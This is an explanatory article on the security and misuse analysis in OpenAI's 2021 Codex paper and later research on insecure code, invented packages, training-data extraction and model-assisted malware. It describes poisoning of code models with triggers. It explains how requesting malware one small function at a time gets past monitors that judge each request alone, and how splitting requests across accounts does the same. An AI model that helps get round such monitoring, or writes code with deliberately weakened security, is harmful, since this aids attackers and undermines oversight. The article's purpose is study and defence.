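# Ariel Herbert-Voss and the Security and Misuse Analysis in the 2021 Codex Paper

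## Herbert-Voss, the Codex paper and what can be attributed to him

Codex is a family of code-writing language models that OpenAI introduced in July 2021. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. To make Codex, OpenAI further trained its existing GPT models, which had up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on Python code from the code-hosting site GitHub. A related production model powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described and tested the models and discussed at length the harm they might do. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security research hire, is the thirty-second of the paper's 58 authors. OpenAI later added a note to its web page for the paper, *Evaluating large language models trained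 on code* (2021), explaining that the coding agent it launched in May 2025 is a different product with the same name.

The training data came from 54 million public repositories. OpenAI collected 179 GB of Python files in May 2020, threw out those that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, and kept 159 GB. To measure the result, the team wrote 164 small programming problems by hand and named the set HumanEval. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a docstring, a plain-English description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and automatic tests (7.7 per problem on average) check whether it works. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, where GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2020, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, and credit if any one of them passed, Codex solved 70.2%. (A table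 later in the paper gives 72.3%.)

The team estimated these scores by drawing n = 200 samples per problem, counting the number c that passed, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random are all wrong. Suppose only 2 of the 200 samples are right. The problem then scores 1% with one attempt and about 75% with 100, which is why the two headline figures differ so much. Someone still has to find the right sample among the 100. For a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, choosing a sample by running the tests solved 77.5% of problems, while choosing by the model's own confidence solved 44.5%.

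By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, far beyond single-function exercises like these. The 2021 models were unreliable even on short instructions. When the team chained simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character, each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. Chen and colleagues considered this weakness when they assessed how the model could be misused.

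### Where the paper deals with risk

The paper discusses harm in Section 7 and four appendices. Section 7.5 covers security, as does Appendix G, which deals with attackers, possible misuse and insecure code. Section 7.8 lists countermeasures for all the risks together, including reviewing users, limiting how fast they can query the model and monitoring their use of it. Section 7.4 covers economic effects, as does Appendix H, which deals with programmers' work, people outside engineering and the software packages that Codex tends to pick. The remaining parts of Section 7 cover over-reliance, misalignment, bias, the environment and the law.

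Chen and colleagues write much more about risks than benefits because, they argue, risks may be subtle or take deliberate effort to address, whereas they expect most users to find the benefits obvious. They add that this emphasis does not mean they expect the technology to do more harm than good, and that they hope other large machine learning projects will publish similar analyses. Their reasoning is fair, but they do not weigh benefits against harms, so Section 7 cannot show which is greater. The section is also not an audit of Copilot, because they base their analysis on the research models.

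### Herbert-Voss's route to OpenAI

Herbert-Voss, who also goes by Ari, had a background in both hacking and machine learning. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* that he was drawn to the online hacker scene at school in Utah and turned away from it after friends "started getting arrested". He later began a PhD at Harvard on machine learning and more efficient algorithms, but dropped out after becoming convinced that larger models trained on more data would gain powerful new abilities.

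Herbert-Voss told Goldman that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, changed "the economics of what it would take to run a cyber campaign". He sent a couple of hacking demonstrations to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy. Both were worried about misuse and asked him to do security research at OpenAI, and he joined that year. This is his own account, given seven years later as his company announced new funding, and in it he doesn't say what the demonstrations did.

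TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026), a short summary of an interview with Herbert-Voss, calls him a core researcher on GPT-3 and Codex and credits him with building OpenAI's first system for monitoring whether customers followed its terms of service. That work would give him a practical connection to the monitoring that Section 7.8 recommends, but the summary does not attribute any part of the Codex paper to him.

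### The GPT-3 threat analysis

Herbert-Voss's role on the previous model, GPT-3, is much better documented. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model, includes a list of who did what. According to that list, Herbert-Voss "conducted the threat analysis of malicious use", with advice from Clark. He is not among the ten people listed separately as having written the paper, so he did the analysis but may not have written the text describing it.

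The analysis follows the outline of a security risk assessment, which identifies threats and their possible impact, judges how likely they are, and combines the two into an estimate of risk. It begins with harmful applications, which could include any activity that depends on writing text, such as misinformation, spam, fraudulent essays and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software). Many of these activities need people who can write well, so a model that writes well could make them easier to start and make existing operations more efficient.

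Next it sorts threat actors by skill and resources. They range from people of low or moderate skill who may be able to build a malicious product to "advanced persistent threats", which are highly skilled, well-funded groups, some working for states, with long-term aims. To study the less skilled, OpenAI watched forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation, malware and computer fraud. It saw a good deal of talk about misuse after the release of GPT-2, much of it following media coverage, but fewer experiments after that and no successful deployments. Advanced groups do not plan in the open, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts, who had seen no change in such groups' operations. The assessment was that language models might not be worth a large investment for these groups, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models beat current methods of producing text and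 because methods of controlling the output were still crude.

In the last part, on incentives, Brown and colleagues write that attackers favor techniques that are cheap, scalable and easy to use. Phishing is popular because it costs little and yields a lot, and a language model could make it cheaper still, but unreliable output limits the benefit. They give the example of a disinformation bot that writes sensible posts 99% of the time and nonsense the other 1%. The operator saves labor but still needs a person to catch the nonsense, which limits how far the operation can grow. They expected researchers to build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more, so they treated the low threat of 2020 as temporary.

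The evidence on actors is the weakest part of the analysis. Monitoring forums detects only people who post there, and Brown and colleagues do not say how many forums they monitored or how much they read. For the most capable groups, they rely on the judgment of unnamed analysts. *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3*, by the security firm NCC Group, points out that the 75-page paper uses the word "security" only once, as an analogy for threat modelling. Counting words is a crude test, since the analysis does discuss phishing, malware and fraud. However, the analysis reports no attempt to attack a computer system with the model's help.

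### What returns in Appendix G

Appendix G of the Codex paper builds on this earlier work. It cites the GPT-3 analysis, calls the threat landscape similar to that of language models in general, and describes the same range of threats, from low-skilled actors to advanced persistent threats. It also reuses the heading "Potential misuse applications" and adds a list of the actors' possible aims, such as making money, causing chaos or obtaining information. The authors again discussed misuse with professional threat analysts and monitored forums, where they found enthusiasm for automating coding tasks but no references to using language models for malware development.

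In 2020, the case against immediate alarm was that language models had not been much better than the methods attackers already used. The 2021 Codex paper no longer gives incentives their own heading, but Chen and colleagues apply the same comparison to code. They conclude that Codex does not "differentially enable" attackers because it is no more efficient or effective than conventional tools. By this standard, a model that writes harmful code can still count as a small risk if attackers could get the same code as easily elsewhere.

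The Codex team ran new experiments in which they asked the model for malicious code, had it look for vulnerabilities and checked whether it would recommend dangerous packages. They concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", though it often chose unsafe encryption settings for users with no bad intent. The security discussion also cites a 2021 paper by Nicholas Carlini, Herbert-Voss and others on extracting training data from language models.

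He therefore probably contributed to Appendix G. But unlike the GPT-3 paper, the Codex paper has no list of contributions, and its acknowledgements include thanks to readers of drafts but no record of who ran which test, so no one can attribute a particular sentence or experiment to him with certainty.

Others on the Codex author list could also have written the security analysis. Matthew Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 and built its security program, as Knight explained in a 2024 episode of OpenSSF's open source security podcast, *What's in the SOSS?*. Knight's teams also did security research with others at the company, and Knight named Fotios Chantzis, another Codex author, as a colleague who had published some of OpenAI's security automation. Knight did not say who wrote the Codex analysis. Gretchen Krueger, also a Codex author, had edited the policy sections of the GPT-3 paper and probed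 them for weaknesses, so the GPT-3 approach could have reached Appendix G through more than one person.

A security specialist named on the paper may also have worked on something other than misuse. Section 2.3 describes a sandbox, a sealed environment in which the team could run untrusted programs without letting them damage the host machine or send data over the network. This was also security engineering, but it served the HumanEval tests rather than the risk analysis.

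### The hazard analysis framework

Five of Herbert-Voss's co-authors on the Codex paper have a more explicit claim to its risk analysis than he does. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and three colleagues set out the method OpenAI used to assess Codex and refer to the risks in the 2021 paper as "our work". The lead author, Heidy Khlaaf, is a former OpenAI safety engineer, according to AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*.

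Hazard analysis comes from the engineering of safety-critical systems, where a fault can kill people. Engineers there usually know how their system can fail. With language models nobody did, so Khlaaf and colleagues began by testing what Codex could do. It handled two or three interdependent variables fairly well, struggled with four or more, and failed on programs whose parts must run at the same time without interfering with each other. They then listed hazards by source, from the model's applications and design to law, security and the economy, and rated each for severity and probability. They had to write new severity definitions, because the standard ones did not cover harms such as manipulation and discrimination. The two ratings together determine what managers should do:

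| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Critical (2) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Major (3) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
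| Minor (4) | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the operator should stop and fix the problem immediately, while "undesirable" means that senior management decides whether to accept the risk. In one worked example, a programmer's code already contains a bug, and Codex adds more defects. Khlaaf and colleagues rate this 2B, or unacceptable, but move it to 2C with controls such as security scanning and better documentation. They rate the use of Codex to build parts of a weapons system 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because the model could not produce anything so complex.

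The grid is less exact than it looks. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that they often lacked the data to calculate probabilities, and that how much each control reduces a risk was still an open question. In the buggy-code example, only such an estimate separates a hazard that should halt operations from one that management may accept.

They recommend that a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law carry out such an assessment, so Herbert-Voss could have taken part in OpenAI's. The only security entry in their published list of pressing hazards, which they shortened for space, is code suggestions that are unintentionally malicious or vulnerable. They discuss people who deliberately write attack code mainly under countermeasures, where they propose detecting and refusing such requests. The part of Appendix G that sorts attackers by skill and considers what Codex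 would add to their existing tools more closely resembles the GPT-3 threat analysis, which OpenAI did credit to Herbert-Voss by name.

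## Insecure code produced without an attacker

Insecure code generation occurs when a model writes code with security flaws that the user did not ask for. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that looks up a customer by name. The function works, but a visitor who types the right characters into the search box can read every customer's record. This is not misuse, because the programmer meant no harm. It also differs from an ordinary bug, which stops a program from doing its job and often shows up in normal testing. An insecure function can pass those tests because they use inputs the programmer expected, while an attacker sends others.

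*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) separates insecure output from attacks on the model itself, such as tampering with its training data. A third category covers later effects. For example, insecure code can end up in public repositories, where future models learn from it.

Codex learned to continue code the way public GitHub code usually continues, and much of that code is careless or outdated. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a model gives the most likely completion, which is not necessarily the best one. Chen and colleagues write that Codex can pick up "bad habits" from its training data. They expected it to follow insecure code with more insecure code even when it could do better.

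### The encryption experiment

To measure how often models produced insecure code without an attacker, the Codex team prompted models of several sizes to set up encryption. They used five prompts across different software libraries, based on Sonar Source's database of Python vulnerabilities, and generated about 30,000 samples. They then removed some samples that they expected to fail at runtime, because models of different sizes differ in how often their code runs.

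The prompts covered two standard encryption methods, RSA and AES. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, so a shorter key is easier to break. The team counted an RSA key as clearly insecure if it was under 2,048 bits, the minimum recommended by MITRE, an organization that catalogs software weaknesses. They counted AES code as clearly insecure if it used ECB mode.

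AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. ECB mode encrypts each block separately with the same key:

Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is a block of the original data, K is the key and Cᵢ is the encrypted block. If two original blocks are equal, their encrypted versions are equal too. Imagine a payroll file in which each salary fills exactly one block:

| Employee | Salary | Encrypted block |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40,000 | X |
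| Ben | 55,000 | Y |
| Carla | 40,000 | X |

Someone who steals the file cannot decrypt X, but can see that Ana and Carla earn the same. If the thief is Ana, she now knows Carla's salary. Safer modes avoid this by mixing in a value that changes from block to block.

Chen and colleagues found that models of various sizes chose clearly insecure settings in "a significant fraction of cases", though their text gives no percentage. They thought this was probably an underestimate, because security standards tighten over time. They also warned that samples outside the "clearly insecure" group are not necessarily secure. For example, the test would not catch a program that created a 2,048-bit key and then printed it in a public log.

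They chose these two settings because cryptographers agree that programmers should generally avoid them and because a program can check for them automatically, so the individual verdicts are reliable. But the 30,000 samples came from only five prompts, so they provide a lot of evidence about those requests and little about other programming tasks. The team itself called for a larger study of the most common vulnerabilities.

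### Is insecure code an alignment failure?

The rate of insecure settings showed no robust trend across more than a tenfold range of model sizes. Chen and colleagues therefore suggested that insecure code was, "at least in this case", an alignment issue, meaning that the model could do what the user wanted but did something else. Their argument also relies on the unstated premise that larger models should have produced less insecure code if a lack of ability caused it, since their HumanEval scores show that they are generally more able.

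Appendix E of the Codex paper sets a stricter test. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell which of the two the user wants. A reworded prompt or a small amount of extra training could show that the model has a capability by bringing the behavior out.

Almost any user would prefer a secure key, so the condition about preference is easy to accept. The models could probably produce one, since the change may be as small as writing 2048 instead of 1024. But a model that has seen both numbers in its training data can output either, even if it has not learned which is safer. The team reports no test of whether the models could distinguish a request for secure code from a request for any code that runs, and nothing in its description indicates that the prompts mentioned security.

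A flat trend is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the larger models in this range knew no more about encryption than the smaller ones. Their higher HumanEval scores do not rule this out.

Appendix E includes a better experiment on ordinary bugs. The team wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems. They then gave the models 158 problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the models to write correct code helped only a little. The runs with correct examples show what the model could do. The encryption experiment has no such comparison, so its result is compatible with misalignment but doesn't establish it.

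Later work suggests that both explanations are partly true. Ji and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which ChatGPT wrote 21 programs. Only five were secure at first, and seven more became secure after the researchers specifically prompted it to correct the code. The model could evidently write safer versions of those seven programs, but there is no such evidence for the other nine.

### Do stronger models write safer code?

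A month after the Codex paper, Pearce and colleagues released the larger study that the Codex team had called for. They gave GitHub Copilot 89 incomplete programs, most of them based on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and requested up to 25 completions for each. They checked the resulting 1,689 programs by hand and with CodeQL, a static analysis tool that scans code for known vulnerability patterns without running it, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

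They had designed each program so that a naive completion could contain a weakness, so 40% is not the rate of insecure code in everyday programming. A 2024 study that Ji and colleagues summarize gives a closer estimate. It examined 452 snippets that Copilot had generated in public projects and found weaknesses in 32.8% of the Python snippets and 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets.

Comparing such figures by year does not reliably show a trend. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that at least 73% of the snippets from seven AI tools were vulnerable, but it tested older tools such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o, and it used CodeQL and GPT-4o itself to detect vulnerabilities. The detection method can greatly affect the result. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) cite a test of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of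 samples and people found it in 74%.

Their own study is the best available evidence on whether newer models are safer, because it gives successive models the same tasks and runs the code they write. It covers 32 models from seven families. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks in five programming languages, 380,800 in total. The prompts did not mention security. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another attacked it with an input designed to trigger a particular weakness.

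Santos de Moura and colleagues focus on the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and resist the attack. Among the newest flagship models it ranged from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This table gives the change in each family when a model gets one attempt:

| Family | First and newest flagship in the study | Change in gap (percentage points) |
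|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) |

Google's models improved more than the small change suggests. Working programs rose from 69% to 94% of the total, and by subtraction, programs that were also secure rose from about 38% to 66%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell from roughly 45% to 30%. Newer models thus write safer code, but a user who accepts a working answer to a security-sensitive request still runs a considerable risk. All the tasks involve such requests, and the study includes no Anthropic models.

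Newer models can also write less secure code than older ones. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble. In one task, older models searched for the user's text literally, while the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated it as a search pattern, which could let an attacker supply a pattern that ties up the computer. Almost every model failed to remove line breaks from text before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

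These results also bear on the alignment argument, since the models could often produce safe code that they did not produce the first time. When each model had 50 attempts at a task, the gap was smaller in every family, because more tasks then had at least one answer that was both working and secure. The surrounding software also mattered. In a task that required checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The models named an algorithm in Python because the library requires it.

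Models still struggle to write larger programs securely. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe BaxBench, a test in which models write complete server applications. Attacks succeeded against around half of the working applications. Chen and colleagues thought future models might learn to write more secure code than the average developer, though they called this far from certain. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), recent studies consistently find more security issues in model-written code than in human-written code.

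### Misspelled and invented packages

Modern programs rely on packages, which are bundles of other people's code that can be installed with one command. Attackers exploit this through typosquatting, which means publishing a malicious package under a name similar to a popular one so that people who mistype the popular name install it. Chen and colleagues examined whether Codex would recommend such packages, or ones with known vulnerabilities. They judged the overall likelihood low, without giving a figure, but found that Codex did not protect users from their own spelling mistakes. When they typed the beginning of a misspelled name that had once belonged to a typosquatted package, Codex completed it. It would also suggest a typosquatted package if they asked for it by name.

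The Codex team did not consider package names that the model makes up. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, presented at USENIX Security in 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and checked the packages mentioned against the official Python and JavaScript registries. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The average was 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT models and 21.7% for open-source models.

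An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented and fill the package with malicious code. This works best when the model keeps inventing the same name, which it often does. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time, while 39% never reappeared. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, so a check for misspellings would miss most of them. Checking that a package exists also fails once the attacker has registered it.

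Extra training on valid answers cut one DeepSeek model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but it also cut the model's HumanEval score by about half, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024. The old prompts may have entered the newer models' training data, which would make these rates underestimates. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. Small models can do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the packages it named.

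All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. Just over half of those names were one character away from a real package's name, which makes the problem more like typosquatting. Real attacks seem uncommon so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using them.

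### Leaked secrets and poisoned training data

Chen and colleagues also warned that Codex might suggest secrets from its training data, such as a password that someone had left in a public file. They cited *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), which Herbert-Voss co-wrote. Carlini's team generated text from GPT-2 and looked for passages to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability compared with a reference such as another language model, a sign of memorization. Of the 1,800 candidates they picked, more than 600 were exact copies of text in the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document.

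Larger models memorized more, so this problem could grow as models improve. Memorized text can also appear without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT also output training data, in response to an attack based on repeating a word or part of a word.

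Chen and colleagues reasoned that because Codex learned from public repositories, any secret it repeated was already compromised. This makes sense for a password, which its owner should have changed, but is less convincing for personal details. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can violate someone's privacy by repeating public information, such as a phone number on a software project's contact page, outside the setting in which the person shared it.

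Attackers can also exploit public training data by publishing code that teaches a model to make bad suggestions, a technique known as poisoning. The Codex paper cites a 2020 study by Schuster and colleagues, who poisoned code-completion models so that a trigger made them recommend improper encryption. A programmer who received such a suggestion from Codex could not easily tell whether an attacker had caused it or the model had learned it from ordinary insecure code. Chen and colleagues reported no poisoning experiment of their own, but they advised treating the training data as untrusted and expected the risk to rise as models became more capable and attracted more attackers.

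## Help for attackers: malware, vulnerability discovery and access limits

Chen and colleagues make two claims about deliberate misuse that are easy to confuse. The first is that Codex does not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development, which concerns novices who cannot yet write a working malicious program. The second is that Codex does not differentially enable attackers, because conventional tools work as well. This concerns anyone who already has those tools.

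Either claim could be true without the other. If a model writes code in seconds that would take an experienced criminal ten minutes, the criminal gains little, but a beginner may gain something they could not have made at all. If a model speeds up the search for rare flaws but raises many false alarms, it could help an expert who can sort through the alarms, but not a beginner.

### What the Codex team tested

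Besides the package tests, Appendix G describes four pieces of evidence on misuse:

| Activity | Finding | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malicious code | Poor at complete programs, able to write usable components | Nothing |
| Finding vulnerabilities | No case in which Codex gave better or faster results | Static analysis tools |
| Writing phishing messages | No advantage | Ordinary language models |
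| Monitoring forums | No references to using language models for malware | Nothing |

Codex struggled to write inputs that trick a database or an operating system into running an attacker's commands, but it easily wrote code that encrypts all the files in a folder. Such code is useful for backup software and for ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment.

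Chen and colleagues do not report how many requests they made in any of these tests, or how often the model succeeded. The number of requests matters because repeated attempts greatly increase the chance of success, as the HumanEval results showed. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. A tester who made ten attempts would probably conclude that the model could not do the task, but an attacker who made 100 and could recognize a working result would probably get one.

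### From the tests to the two claims

The argument about novices is roughly that Codex does not lower the barrier for them because they need a complete program and it cannot write one. This argument is weak because it assumes that parts of a program are of little use to a novice. Chen and colleagues write that Codex excels at boilerplate, which they define as code that takes experienced engineers little mental effort but is a step beyond copying and pasting. By that definition, an expert saves a few minutes, while someone without the experience gains most.

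Still, a beginner with a set of parts has to join them, and Codex was bad at chaining steps. The team measured a two- to threefold drop in its pass rate for each added step, so five extra steps would cut the rate by a factor of 32 to 243. The claim about novices was therefore plausible in 2021. But the team inferred it from the model's output and reports no experiment that tested it directly by comparing beginners' attempts at a task with and without Codex.

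The claim about conventional tools rests on less evidence than its wording suggests, because only the vulnerability test compared Codex with such tools. The phishing test compared it with other language models. That test showed, unsurprisingly, that training on code did not make a model better at deceiving people, but it did not test whether language models in general beat the methods phishers already used.

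None of the tests measured cost, either. An attack that takes $1,000 of skilled labor is not worth making on a victim who would yield $100. If software can do the same work for $10, the attack becomes worthwhile, even if the software is no better than a skilled person. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents change attackers' economics in this way because an attacker can run many at once.

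The silence on forums is the least informative of the four findings. Advanced groups do not plan in public, as the GPT-3 analysis had already acknowledged, and few outsiders can have tried Codex before the paper came out. Chen and colleagues did notice enthusiasm, mainly for freely available models, and took this as a reason to keep monitoring.

Jennifer Fernick of NCC Group, an outside observer, was less confident about what the models could do. In a December 2021 post, Fernick asked whether GPT-3 or Codex could write exploits, programs that use a particular vulnerability, and answered "we don't know". It seemed plausible to Fernick because the models could already write working code and had learned from text that explains vulnerabilities, often with examples. Fernick proposed a benchmark for exploit writing, including exploits for known flaws in unpatched systems, and added a risk to the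 paper's list, that someone might deliberately ask a model for subtly flawed code. The post is theoretical, as Fernick says, so it does not contradict the Codex team's results, but it is a fair criticism of how little they had measured.

### Polymorphic malware

Chen and colleagues name polymorphic malware as a possible exception to their claim about conventional tools. Traditional antivirus software blocks files that match stored fingerprints of known malicious files. Polymorphic malware avoids a match by changing its implementation while still doing the same thing.

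Two programs can do the same job with different instructions. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Both return 5,050 for n = 100, but a fingerprint of one does not match the other. Malware authors have long had tools for disguising a program automatically. A language model might go further and write a new program each time, because it generates text partly at random and can answer the same request in many ways.

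Variety can also protect software. Some attacks corrupt a program's memory and depend on knowing exactly how that memory is laid out. If every copy differs, an attack that works on one may fail on the next. Chen and colleagues mention this benefit. They say a more capable model could "conceivably" bring about the danger, but they report no test of it.

Botacin published such a test on GPT-3 in *GPThreats-3* (2023). When he asked directly for malware, the model wrote nothing resembling a real sample. It did much better when he split a program into small functions and described each one separately. By combining different versions of these functions, he produced 4,820 working variants, which he checked with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Every variant set off at least 4 engines, and the most detected set off 55. This spread supports the Codex paper's concern,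 because programs that did the same thing differed greatly in how easily antivirus software caught them.

Botacin checked GPT-3's knowledge against about 21,000 real malware samples, which used 11,775 different library functions. GPT-3 could correctly handle only about 2,700 of those functions, or 23%, though he judged that this might be enough for many common malware tasks.

Botacin's main hypothesis was that less skilled attackers would benefit most. His alternative was that skilled attackers might build the model into a kit and supply it to others. The results fit the alternative better, because someone had to know which parts to ask the model for. Such a kit would still make attacks easier for novices, but only after an expert had prepared it.

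### Malware that calls a language model

By late 2025 attackers had moved beyond asking models for code in advance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that uses AI and changes its behavior during an attack, and reports that adversaries had deployed such tools in active operations. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) lists the five families that Google named: Fruitshell, Promptflux, Promptsteal, Promptlock and Quietvault. A group linked to Russia, the kind of actor that forum monitoring would have missed, used Promptsteal against Ukraine.

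Decipher, in *Google* (2025), described the capabilities of Promptflux and Promptsteal as "still nascent". At the BSides Las Vegas hacker conference the same year, the security researcher Candid Wueest presented malware he had built to rewrite its own code using a language model. According to SC Media's *BSides LV*, he tried five models and got working malware about 80% of the time, but the result was an ordinary program for stealing information. He also pointed out that varied code does not escape behavioral monitoring, in which security software watches what a program does, since every version still collects passwords and sends them to the attacker.

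Wueest also said in his talk that models need "a lot of hand-holding" to write malware, and that the user has to know something about malware and about turning code into a working application. But he mentioned arrests in China and Japan of people accused of using ChatGPT to write ransomware. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a hacker who used Anthropic's model Claude to create and market his own ransomware. Such cases show that people have completed malicious products with a model's help. They don't show how far the same people would have got without one, so they don't establish that models lower the barrier to entry for novices.

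The claim about conventional tools has held up less well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 attackers became more productive at researching their targets, manipulating people and developing malware. These gains sound modest, and attackers already did this kind of work. But an attacker who becomes more productive by adding a language model to their existing tools has gained something those tools did not provide.

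### Vulnerabilities that depend on context

Chen and colleagues expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding flaws that depend on what the software is for. Static analysis tools often miss these flaws, though they are good at finding ones that a fixed rule can describe. For example, an online shop might let any logged-in customer open any invoice by changing the number in the web address. Every line of the code may look normal, but nothing checks whether the invoice belongs to that customer. A tool cannot recognize this flaw without information about who is supposed to see which invoices.

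Models have since become much better at hacking tasks in general. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores on Cybench, a widely used benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organizations because of the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Mozilla then fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found in the Firefox browser. In a post that LWN quoted in *Firefox*, Mozilla wrote that it had found "no category or complexity of vulnerability" that people could find and the model could not. It added that computers had been completely incapable of such work a few months earlier.

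This is strong evidence that models can now find flaws by reasoning about code, which previously only human experts could do. It is less direct evidence about flaws like the invoice one, because browsers must prevent much the same things for every user, whereas a particular business's rules may appear nowhere in its code. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cautions that outsiders did not know how many false alarms the model raised for each real flaw. It adds that such models work best on software similar to their training data, such as major browsers, so they are likely to do worse on medical devices, industrial control systems and custom-built financial software. The forecast has largely come true for well-known public code, but the evidence is weaker for the obscure systems where context matters most.

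### Limits on access

Chen and colleagues thought that two of the countermeasures in Section 7.8, rate limits and monitoring, could manage the threat of polymorphic malware in the near term, together with ordinary application security. But they warned that the effectiveness of these measures "may scale sublinearly" as models improve, so protection may grow more slowly than capability.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" gives no measurements or formula for how better models could weaken access limits, but a hypothetical rate limit illustrates the effect. Suppose a service allows 200 requests a day and 1% of an attacker's requests produce something usable, so the attacker gets two usable results a day. If a better model raises the success rate to 50%, the attacker gets 100 under the same limit. To bring that back to two, the provider would have to cut the limit to four requests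 a day, and honest customers would leave.

A monitor can easily recognize a request for a whole malicious program, but a request to encrypt a folder is not suspicious in itself. A monitor that judges each request separately will therefore have trouble detecting Botacin's method of asking for one small function at a time. He used OpenAI's public service, which is the kind of access these controls are meant to govern. A provider can look at a customer's requests together, but someone may spread them over several accounts or companies.

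Reviewing users before granting access avoids some of this. Anthropic took a strict version of this approach with Mythos Preview. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Anthropic formed a consortium of technology firms to find and patch vulnerabilities in critical software with the model, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. This gives defenders a head start until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere.

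All these controls depend on a provider between the user and the model. Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer, where no company counts or reads the requests. Scientific American reported that researchers had built a prototype worm, malware that spreads between devices by itself, with a freely available model. They kept it in an isolated virtual environment. The Codex team had seen in 2021 that forum users were most interested in freely available models, but the access controls in Section 7.8 apply to models offered as a service.

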